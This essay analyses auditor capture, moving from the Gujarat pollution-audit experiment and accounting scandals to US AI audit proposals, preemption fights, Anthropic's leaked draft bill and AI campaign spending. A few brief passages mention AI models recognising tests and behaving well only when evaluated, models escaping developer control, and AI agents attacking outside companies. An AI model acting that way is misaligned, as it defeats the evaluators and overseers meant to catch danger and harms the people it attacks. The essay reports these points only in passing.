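The best evidence on auditor capture comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required heavily polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose its auditor from a list of approved firms and paid for the audit. The auditor measured the plant's pollution and reported to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

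Their experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. They chose 233 of the plants at random to follow new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff then measured the same pollutants again at some of the plants. Auditors knew about these back-checks in advance, and in the second year their pay also depended on their accuracy.

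Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but back-checks showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as would be expected if auditors were making up numbers so that plants would pass.

Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met a pollution limit. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time were also more truthful under the new ones. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, so the false reports came from their incentives.

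The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, roughly the difference between an average plant and one at the 42nd percentile for pollution. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. This makes sense because the regulator could close a plant but mostly reserved its heavy penalties for extreme violations.

The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it didn't measure the separate effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks. More scrutiny doesn't always help. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, reports a companion experiment in which the regulator inspected a random group of plants about twice as often. Inspectors found more violations, but the regulator rarely imposed heavier penalties and pollution hardly fell. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

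### Credit ratings and company accounts

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors paid for ratings until the 1970s, when the agencies began charging borrowers instead. Moody's switched in 1970 and its rival Standard & Poor's in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) found that in the years between, when only Moody's of the two charged borrowers, it gave the same bonds higher ratings on average than Standard & Poor's did. The difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's also began charging borrowers, because its ratings rose.

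The consequences became severe when a few investment banks, each a large repeat client of the rating agencies, began selling mortgage securities in bulk. The official US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to such securities, so that banks could no longer choose their own raters. House and Senate negotiators replaced the board with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) never created an assignment system. Congress also gave the SEC more power to inspect the agencies. The industry accepted more supervision but kept control of appointments, a precedent AI developers would probably like to follow.

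Congress went further with company accounts. The auditor Arthur Andersen had approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000. Andersen had thousands of clients and should have put its reputation before any one of them, but Enron mattered a great deal to the partners who handled it. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made independent directors responsible for hiring auditors and banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also created a board to inspect auditors, funded by a compulsory fee on listed companies.

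These inspections are a form of back-check, and they still find many problems. In 2023 the board's inspectors judged that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits reviewed, though the inspectors deliberately pick risky audits. A back-check works only if auditors don't know in advance which audits will be inspected. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the board and used them to find out which of its audits would be, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty.

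### The Massachusetts proposal

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill that contained the strictest AI audit rules of any American state. *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment to the bill, contains the rules. They would apply to the same large developers as California's law because they use the same computing and revenue thresholds.

Each large developer would need a yearly compliance audit, as in Illinois. It would also have to publish a report on its models' catastrophic risks, update it at least every 180 days, and have outside evaluators test its models at least every 120 days. The evaluators would assess each type of catastrophic risk and how far the models could automate AI research, and say whether they disagreed with anything in the developer's report.

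Evaluators would get unredacted documents, reasonable answers to their questions and access to the developer's most capable models. The developer could restrict copying and note-taking and require evaluators to work on its premises. Those restrictions protect a model's parameters from theft, but a hostile developer could use them to slow the work down. Evaluators would publish their findings themselves within 30 days of giving them to the developer, with redactions only for reasons such as trade secrets and security. This is much better than requiring the developer's approval of the report.

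The proposal does less about appointment and payment. The developer would choose the evaluator and could pay it market rates, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. But nothing would stop the developer from hiring a more agreeable evaluator next time. The 120-day cycle would let it switch at least three times a year, rather than once with a yearly audit. Evaluators would have to certify to the attorney general that they were independent of the developer, and list their funding and any other work they did for the developer.

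The attorney general would also have to set standards for evaluators, explore licensing them and, if the legislature provides money, arrange government or pooled funding. The funding arrangement could become something like Gujarat's central fund, though the text doesn't include random assignment of evaluators. The attorney general could also rate evaluators, partly on whether they had found real risks and partly on feedback from developers, so companies would have some influence over the ratings of their own evaluators. The timing is awkward because evaluations would start in January 2027, while the attorney general would have a year to produce the plan.

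The rules may never take effect. The House version of the bill has no AI provisions, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). Negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a joint text since 30 July, and the bill will lapse if they don't finish by 5 January 2027.

### Why Anthropic and its rivals disagreed

Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026). The company argued that the industry shouldn't assess its own safety, 中财网's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026) reports. The safety groups Encode and Secure AI Project also support the proposal, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

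OpenAI asked legislators to copy Illinois instead. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI also warned that the evaluations would slow the release of models that defend against cyberattacks. They could if they occupied the staff who prepare releases, but nothing in the Massachusetts text requires developers to finish an evaluation before releasing a model. Ryan notes that the state couldn't use the findings to halt development.

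Google objected that developers couldn't be sure what counted as compliance because no testing standards exist yet (Shopifreaks, *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations*, 2026). This is the better objection, especially given the attorney general's timetable. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* favours annual "procedural audits" under a new oversight body. Those would avoid the problem of missing standards but wouldn't address whether a model is dangerous. Some of the industry opposed even weaker requirements. The trade groups CCIA and SIIA (2026) wrote against an earlier version of the AI section three weeks before the Senate adopted the evaluator amendment.

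Cost explains little of the disagreement. If each evaluation cost $5 million, three a year would cost a developer with $50 billion in revenue 0.03 per cent of that revenue. For a developer that had just passed the $500 million threshold, they would cost 3 per cent, as much as a token tax. Large developers would be more concerned that every few months an outside auditor would publish an opinion of their models that customers, investors and lawyers for injured people could read.

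Anthropic's support for the proposal is fairly good evidence that it was concerned about risk, and better evidence than its endorsement of California's law. The proposal goes beyond what Anthropic had already promised, and a company that mainly wanted uniform rules would have opposed it because it would apply in only one state. However, Anthropic had less to fear from the proposal than its rivals did. In February 2026 it had promised to publish risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, so the proposal would hold competitors to something close to its own policy. It may also have expected to compare well with them.

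### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal audit bill began as a discussion draft in June 2026 from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, verification organisations licensed by states would have audited developers twice a year. The Commerce Department's CAISI would have received $100 million a year, partly to oversee the system. State licensing is risky because developers could hire evaluators from whichever state had the easiest requirements.

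The draft would also have shielded verification organisations from some lawsuits. Few might otherwise accept a job in which one missed danger could bankrupt them. But the shield would remove a reason to be careful, so their care would depend more on the threat of losing the licence.

In July the sponsors introduced the central part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. The act would require large developers to have an independent audit every year. The largest, probably about five companies, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess them continuously. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would run the system, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the industry.

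These organisations would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the Commerce Secretary could then suspend the model, initially for up to 45 days. But a developer would hire its own auditor, and would have much more reason to want a lenient one if a referral could shut down its best product. The bill relies on the Under Secretary's supervision to counter this, but it provides no money for the Under Secretary, and the Commerce Secretary could fill the post without the Senate's consent.

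By December Trahan had revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that the new version keeps a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and that it would leave stronger state laws in place. But it sets no binding federal safety standards, so an auditor could find that a developer had followed a weak plan and have no federal rule for judging the plan inadequate.

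The licensing bills depend on evaluators even more. Under the MONITOR Act, a verification organisation's opinion would help decide whether a model could go on sale, so assigning evaluators by lot would matter more there than in a disclosure law. The SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators, who don't depend on developers for business but may later want to work for them.

### The White House deadline

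OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The promise grew out of the accord they signed with President Trump in September, which had no enforcement mechanism. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding".

The deadline came from the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). The companies also agreed to form internal teams to monitor safety by the same date, to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a review by an independent committee of their boards. *White House says AI labs will hire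 auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A developer could sign a contract on 31 December and keep its promise even if no audit took place. The auditors would also start a month before the companies' standards were due.

The board committee is the most promising part, since it resembles the independent directors who hire auditors under Sarbanes-Oxley. It would matter more if it chose the auditor and received the findings directly. Clayton, a former SEC chairman, may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The American securities industry has such a body, but the SEC supervises it by statute. Without similar supervision, AI developers could end up writing the standards, choosing the auditors and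 paying them.

| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who can act on a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | Plant | Plant | State regulator |
| Gujarat, experiment | Random draw | Central fund | State regulator |
| Massachusetts proposal | Developer | Developer, unless the state arranges other funding | Public, but the state can't halt a model |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Developer | Developer | Commerce Secretary |
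| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Developer and its board |

All three AI schemes let developers choose their own evaluators, as Gujarat let plants choose their auditors before the experiment. Random assignment would be harder in AI because evaluators are few and have different specialities. But Massachusetts would allow separate evaluators for separate risks, so an official could, for example, pick at random from the qualified cyberattack specialists. Developers would want a right to object to an evaluator that also worked for a competitor, and they should probably have one.

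Back-checks could work better for AI than for factories, because a factory's emissions vary from day to day, whereas a developer can store an exact copy of a model for a second team to test in the same way. CAISI could repeat a random sample of evaluations like this. An evaluator's overall judgement would be harder to check, since two honest experts may disagree about whether a risk is low. Back-checks may also miss a problem if the model recognises the test and behaves well for both teams.

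Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant. More truthful reports from Massachusetts evaluators would change developers' behaviour only through embarrassment, lawsuits and lost customers. The fall in false reports in Gujarat is therefore a better guide to what would happen in Massachusetts than the fall in pollution.

### What developers will fight over

California dropped yearly audits from SB 53 in 2025 to satisfy opponents, although the audits wouldn't have started until 2030. A year later, OpenAI recommended yearly audits to Massachusetts. Developers can accept an audit because it costs them little, delays nothing and lets them tell customers and judges that an outsider has checked their work. It may also burden newcomers more than established developers.

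Developers have much more to lose from the details of audits than from the general idea. An evaluator that a developer didn't choose might be a harsh critic or a future employee of a rival. Giving evaluators wide access increases the chance that secrets leak, and a published warning could become evidence in court. If a bad report can also stop a model, being audited carries some of the same risk as applying for a licence. We should therefore expect developers to endorse audits in general but lobby for compliance checks instead of evaluations, a free choice of auditor, and findings that go to their own boards. OpenAI and Google have already argued for compliance checks, and the White House accord lets all six companies choose their auditors. These are the places to look for capture, though by Carpenter and Moss's test none of this qualifies unless it leaves the public worse off.

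Audit requirements should last once auditing firms depend on them for income. American accounting firms have defended the rule requiring them to check listed companies' internal controls, and their trade body has opposed wider exemptions from it. Congress exempted small companies in 2010 and many newly listed ones in 2012, but the rule still applies to large ones. AI evaluators would be a small group with a lot at stake, the kind of group that Olson expected to organise. Massachusetts would also help to fund new evaluators.

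Evaluators would defend the audit requirement more reliably than the quality of the audits. In 2000, when the SEC proposed to stop accounting firms from selling consulting services to the companies they audited, the largest firms lobbied against it and won a weaker rule, a year before Enron collapsed. Evaluators with good relationships with developers might similarly campaign for more audits but against assigning evaluators to developers at random.

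## Federal preemption and Anthropic's draft bill

A developer that dislikes a state's audit rules can lobby the state or ask Congress to override the rules. A federal AI law could be a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which doesn't. Developers that ask for preemption usually mean a ceiling.

### Why the level of government matters

Developers mostly complain about the cost of obeying fifty different laws. Suppose a developer spends $2 million on complying with the first state's law and $500,000 on each further one. Complying with all fifty would cost $26.5 million, equal to 0.05 per cent of a large developer's $50 billion revenue or 66 per cent of a start-up's $40 million revenue. The complaint is strongest for small companies, but the state laws on frontier models exempt small companies from most duties and are largely copied from one another.

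Large developers have better reasons to care about preemption. They train one model for the whole country, so the strictest state's rules can in effect apply everywhere. If Massachusetts required outside tests every 120 days, a developer would have to test the same model it sells in every other state. Safety campaigners also have many chances to get a strict law passed. If ten states each have an independent 10 per cent chance of passing one this year, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent. A federal ceiling replaces those ten contests with one in Congress, which rarely passes legislation.

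American car makers faced a similar situation in the 1960s. California had begun to limit exhaust fumes and other states were considering it, so the industry accepted national standards in return for uniformity. A 1967 law overrode the states' standards for new cars, with an exception for California. Elliott, Ackerman and Millian argued in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985) that the threat of inconsistent state laws helps to explain why industries came to support federal pollution law. A developer that supports a federal AI law may therefore want the federal rule itself or only want to override state laws.

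### The attempt to ban state AI laws

In March 2025 OpenAI and Google each asked the White House to support preemption. Two months later the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. The bill contained no federal rules to replace them.

A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but only if its provisions are really about taxes or spending. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee tried to meet this condition by tying the ban on state AI regulation to federal money for broadband. By then the ban had opponents in both parties. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican, turned against the ban after voting for the House bill, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, also opposed it. In a joint letter, 260 state legislators, half of them Republicans, objected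 to the ban, and Dario Amodei argued against it in the *New York Times*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose home state of Tennessee protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The ban's breadth hurt its chances. Olson thought an industry was strongest on questions that mattered mainly to itself, and the ban covered laws that mattered to nearly everyone. Musicians and child-safety groups would have had nothing to defend if it had covered only frontier safety laws.

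Trump next tried to block state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome" and threatened to withhold grants, according to AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. An executive order can't override a state law by itself. Six months later, the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding any money, and legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before.

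### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 preemption came back to Congress with something offered in exchange. Jay Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 ban, had looked for months for a Democratic partner, and Lori Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos. Their Great American AI Act was a 269-page discussion draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. A developer that broke the rules for a year could owe $365 million, whereas California's largest fine is $1 million per violation. (Roll Call says that the federal testing body, CAISI, would have licensed the auditors, not the states, as Zweifel-Keegan reported.)

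In return, the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the legal scholar Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of the preemption.

Bullock worried that courts would consider a law's effect as well as its wording. In 2012, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from pigs that slaughterhouses had treated inhumanely. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the Court found that the sales ban effectively did so. By the same logic, a state law on how chatbots talk to children could count as regulating development if companies could comply only by retraining their models. The draft would also have blocked whatever laws states might pass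 from 2027 through 2029, when the risks may be greater and easier to see.

He also made the best case for federal rules. California can't do much about a developer that publishes a vague framework, and he gives xAI's as an example. The draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for these frameworks and let CAISI write detailed rules for auditors, which few states have the staff to do. But the draft was unclear about what would happen if a developer ignored an auditor's advice.

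Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned a floor into a ceiling. NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the effort overall but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime". Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* quotes the sponsors as writing that a framework should be "durable enough to survive changes in Congress, administrations, and political priorities". That goal is hard to reconcile with Roll Call's report that CAISI's authority would have expired after three years.

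### From a ceiling to a floor

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal rules in their place |
|---|---|---|
| House ban, May 2025 | Most AI-specific laws, for ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on model development, for three years | Disclosure, incident reports, audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frontier safety laws | Audits, with a power to suspend models |
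| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Frontier safety laws, and state orders to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Outside evaluations, with blocking by court order |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act, December 2026 | None that are stronger | Approval, or a power to block models |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act was narrower than the June draft. Hashim describes it as overriding state laws like California's, New York's and Illinois's but sparing those on child safety. This is close to the one-for-one exchange Bullock had said he could accept. By December Trahan had dropped even this narrower preemption.

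Several developments changed the politics. Bullock credits Mythos with making officials take security risks seriously, and thinks the sudden order against Fable 5 showed why Congress needed to act. Hashim points to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents attacked outside companies, and to warnings from developers' own employees. The timing suggests that Mythos made federal rules possible without protecting state ones, since the June draft that followed it still contained broad preemption. Overriding the states became harder to defend after the summer's attacks and a bad election for the industry.

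### What Anthropic asked for in private

A company's private requests are usually better evidence of what it wants than its public ones. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. The draft would have made it difficult for the government to block a deployment that failed its tests, a power Anthropic had endorsed in its framework that June.

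Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The harm also had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The damage and casualty figures came from California's law, which uses them to determine which risks a developer must plan for, often years ahead, but the draft would have used them to determine when the government could act. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance each year of helping someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. That is 20,000 expected deaths a year, but a judge could reasonably rule that the risk was not imminent.

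Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would also have had to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. Hashim reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale. The model would have stayed on the market during the case, whereas when an agency can act first, the product stays off the market while the company sues.

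Evaluators would have registered with the department but certified their own competence. Developers could have paid them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Bullock said auditors would end up competing to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Even Gujarat's factories had to choose from a list of approved auditors. Evaluators would have had to tell the department about an imminent risk within 72 hours. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, notes that they would probably have been the government's only source of information inside the company. The department would have had to prove its case in court using information from an evaluator the developer had picked.

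Under the draft, the department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe. Only Congress could have made the rules stricter, because the draft would have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. These seem to include the Massachusetts evaluation rules, which Anthropic had praised as the strongest in the country. States would have kept their laws on child safety and civil rights.

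Hashim thought parts of the draft were better than the FRONTIER Act. He praised its provisions on developers' security, models that escape containment, and the risks of automated AI research.

### Anthropic's answers

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days. He said the draft translated the June framework into legislative language for a few interested offices and left out some things Anthropic wanted. He admitted that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said the thresholds probably needed another look. He added that some members of Congress have strong reservations about passing an AI law that doesn't limit regulation at either the state or the federal level.

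Cimino compared preemption in the draft with federal law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, but those examples help his critics more than they help him. The federal government licenses every nuclear plant and approves every high-risk device before sale, so the states yielded to a regulator that could itself refuse permission. Under Anthropic's draft, they would have yielded to a department that had to ask a judge to intervene.

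In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a more ambitious set of principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside developers with access like an employee's, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the whole frontier. Anthropic had already begun working with such evaluators. The last two principles would burden Anthropic far more than anything in the October draft, and Cimino had explained in October that Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to be included. However, principles are easier to support than specific clauses, and the June framework also sounded stronger than the text that followed it.

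### Court review and political abuse

Cimino defended requiring a court order by saying that the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse". Anthropic has more reason than most companies to make this argument after the June order against its own models. Federal judges have life tenure and don't depend on a president's goodwill, so requiring their approval would make it harder to use a suspension as a threat or a punishment.

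But too high a bar can make a power useless, as Cimino himself acknowledged. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, spent ten years preparing a ban on asbestos under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. In 1991 a federal court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency hadn't shown that it had chosen the least burdensome option. The agency then largely gave up trying to ban existing chemicals under that act until Congress rewrote it in 2016.

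Cimino said that a court should be able to act quickly in an emergency, as it can with urgent dangers at work. The workplace safety law lets a judge stop a dangerous activity for up to five days before hearing from the employer. Mowshowitz thinks this is much closer than Anthropic's draft to acting first and arguing afterwards. He wants the government to be able to take a model down immediately and the developer to be able to challenge the decision quickly in court.

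A short suspension followed by a hearing would meet most of both sides' concerns. If a model earns $12 billion a year, a ten-day suspension costs its developer about $330 million. The suspension is worth that cost if the chance of a $1 trillion disaster in those ten days is more than about one in 3,000. The length of a suspension matters almost as much as who orders it, because the 45 days in the July FRONTIER Act would cost about $1.5 billion.

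A bigger weakness in the defence is that someone mainly worried about political abuse would start with export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June. Cimino said the draft wouldn't replace those controls. Stanciuc reports that it would have barred any agency except Commerce from suspending a model, but export controls already belong to Commerce. So the draft would have put a judge between the government and an openly declared safety order, while apparently leaving the department's more arbitrary power alone.

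### Was it capture?

The draft doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires policy to shift away from the public interest as well as action by the company. Anthropic clearly acted, but policy hasn't shifted. Nobody had introduced the draft as a bill, and Anthropic promised to revise it once it became public.

If Congress had enacted the October text instead of the FRONTIER Act, the case would be much stronger. A critic could say that the public needs a government able to stop a dangerous model quickly, that the draft made this harder, and that Anthropic wrote the clauses that did so. Anthropic's intent would still be in dispute. Hashim thinks the company was protecting itself from a capricious administration, while Mowshowitz thinks it put its business first. The same clause serves both purposes, so even Anthropic's internal messages might not settle which motive came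 first.

If Anthropic's draft bill was capture, it was the corrosive kind, which weakens regulation, because the draft raised no barrier against newcomers. A start-up could hire a cheap, self-certified evaluator as easily as Anthropic could. Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation to keep out competitors therefore explains very little about this bill, and fear of an official veto explains it better.

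### Campaign money

Developers and their investors also tried to influence who would write the federal law, mainly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI developers and a few leading individuals at over $180 million, including those to groups that don't disclose their donors.

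Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and one national rulebook in place of state laws, told NOTUS (2026) that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its largest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, as well as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its advocacy arm had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that none of the money is spent on elections, and Amodei gave $1 million himself (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

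AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats. More than a quarter of it went to one Democratic primary in New York City, in which Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, was running. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million for him, and Fortune (2026) reports that pro-safety groups spent $19 million in total. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who then promised to pursue the same AI policies.

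Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone on contested general-election races. The most that Leading the Future spent on any of these races was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, warns against trusting the high success rates that such groups report, because they spread money over safe seats. She found that candidates backed by the main cryptocurrency super PAC won all 74 races in which they were the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

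Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that in October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Brockman told staff he had no plans for a second $25 million gift. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million left.

These results fit Peltzman's account, in which an industry gets less from politicians as voters pay more attention. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats win control of Congress, and on the same day voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But Republicans had other troubles, so the candidates backed by AI money may have lost for those reasons and not because of AI. Election results also don't show how many legislators avoided AI bills for fear of being targeted as Bores was. The money is also a small expense for the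 donors, since a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $79 million in about 14 hours.

### Quieter forms of influence

Two studies have looked beyond campaign spending. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about what capture would look like, which companies were trying to influence policy, and how. The experts worried most about having no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence what policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine the management of information. Seven mentioned companies' status among officials, and seven the media.

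The experts' main fears and Anthropic's draft both resemble corrosive capture, and offering ready-made text to a busy congressional office is a good example of agenda-setting. But the counts show only which channels the experts thought of, and don't measure how much each one changed any law. There were also only seventeen experts, and people who agree to talk about capture may be quicker than others to see it.

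Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2026) studied capture more broadly in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They compiled 27 mechanisms in five categories and searched 100 news articles for them by hand, finding 249 instances. The most frequent categories were influencing public debate and evading or disputing the interpretation of existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. Companies and officials often justified these practices by arguing that regulation stifles innovation.

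The list helps show where to look for capture, but it is a poor measure of how much there is. Journalists write about open conflict, so a quiet change to a definition may never appear in the sample. Anthropic's draft became news only because somebody leaked it. The study also counts as capture some conduct that Carpenter and Moss would not. A company that makes a bad argument in public hasn't captured anything unless policy changes, and one that breaks copyright law is disobeying a rule rather than rewriting it.

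### When preemption makes a rule last

A federal law can outlast state laws because it takes another act of Congress to repeal it. Companies also build their compliance around a single standard, which gives them a reason to defend it. But a weak federal law is just as hard to change.

Temporary preemption doesn't avoid this problem. In 1998 Congress banned new state taxes on internet access for three years, the same period as in the Great American AI Act. It extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. When preemption is due to expire, the industry that benefits from it will be well organised, while the people who might have gained from state laws that never passed won't know who they are.

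Leaving states free to act can also lead to a stronger federal law later. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 was weak, but it left states considerable room to regulate chemicals, and many did. By 2016, chemical companies wanted uniform rules badly enough to support a tougher federal law that limited what states could do. The House passed it 403 to 12. If the 1976 act had shut the states out entirely, the companies would have had little reason to support the tougher law.

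Preemption is most dangerous when a federal agency can't or won't act. If a president leaves CAISI unstaffed, California's attorney general can still enforce state law against developers, unless Congress has overridden it, in which case they face no regulator even though the federal law remains in effect. Anthropic's draft would have made this risk unusually high, because the Commerce Department couldn't have updated the standards even under a president who wanted it to.

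The December bills avoid the problem by leaving stronger state laws alone, but that removes the main thing developers hoped to get from Congress. It may also lose the sponsors Republican votes they need in the Senate. If a federal law can't pass without some preemption, Congress could limit it to duties that the federal law replaces, and let it lapse whenever the regulator misses a deadline for writing rules or falls below a set level of funding. Developers that wanted to keep their single national standard would then have to lobby for a working regulator.
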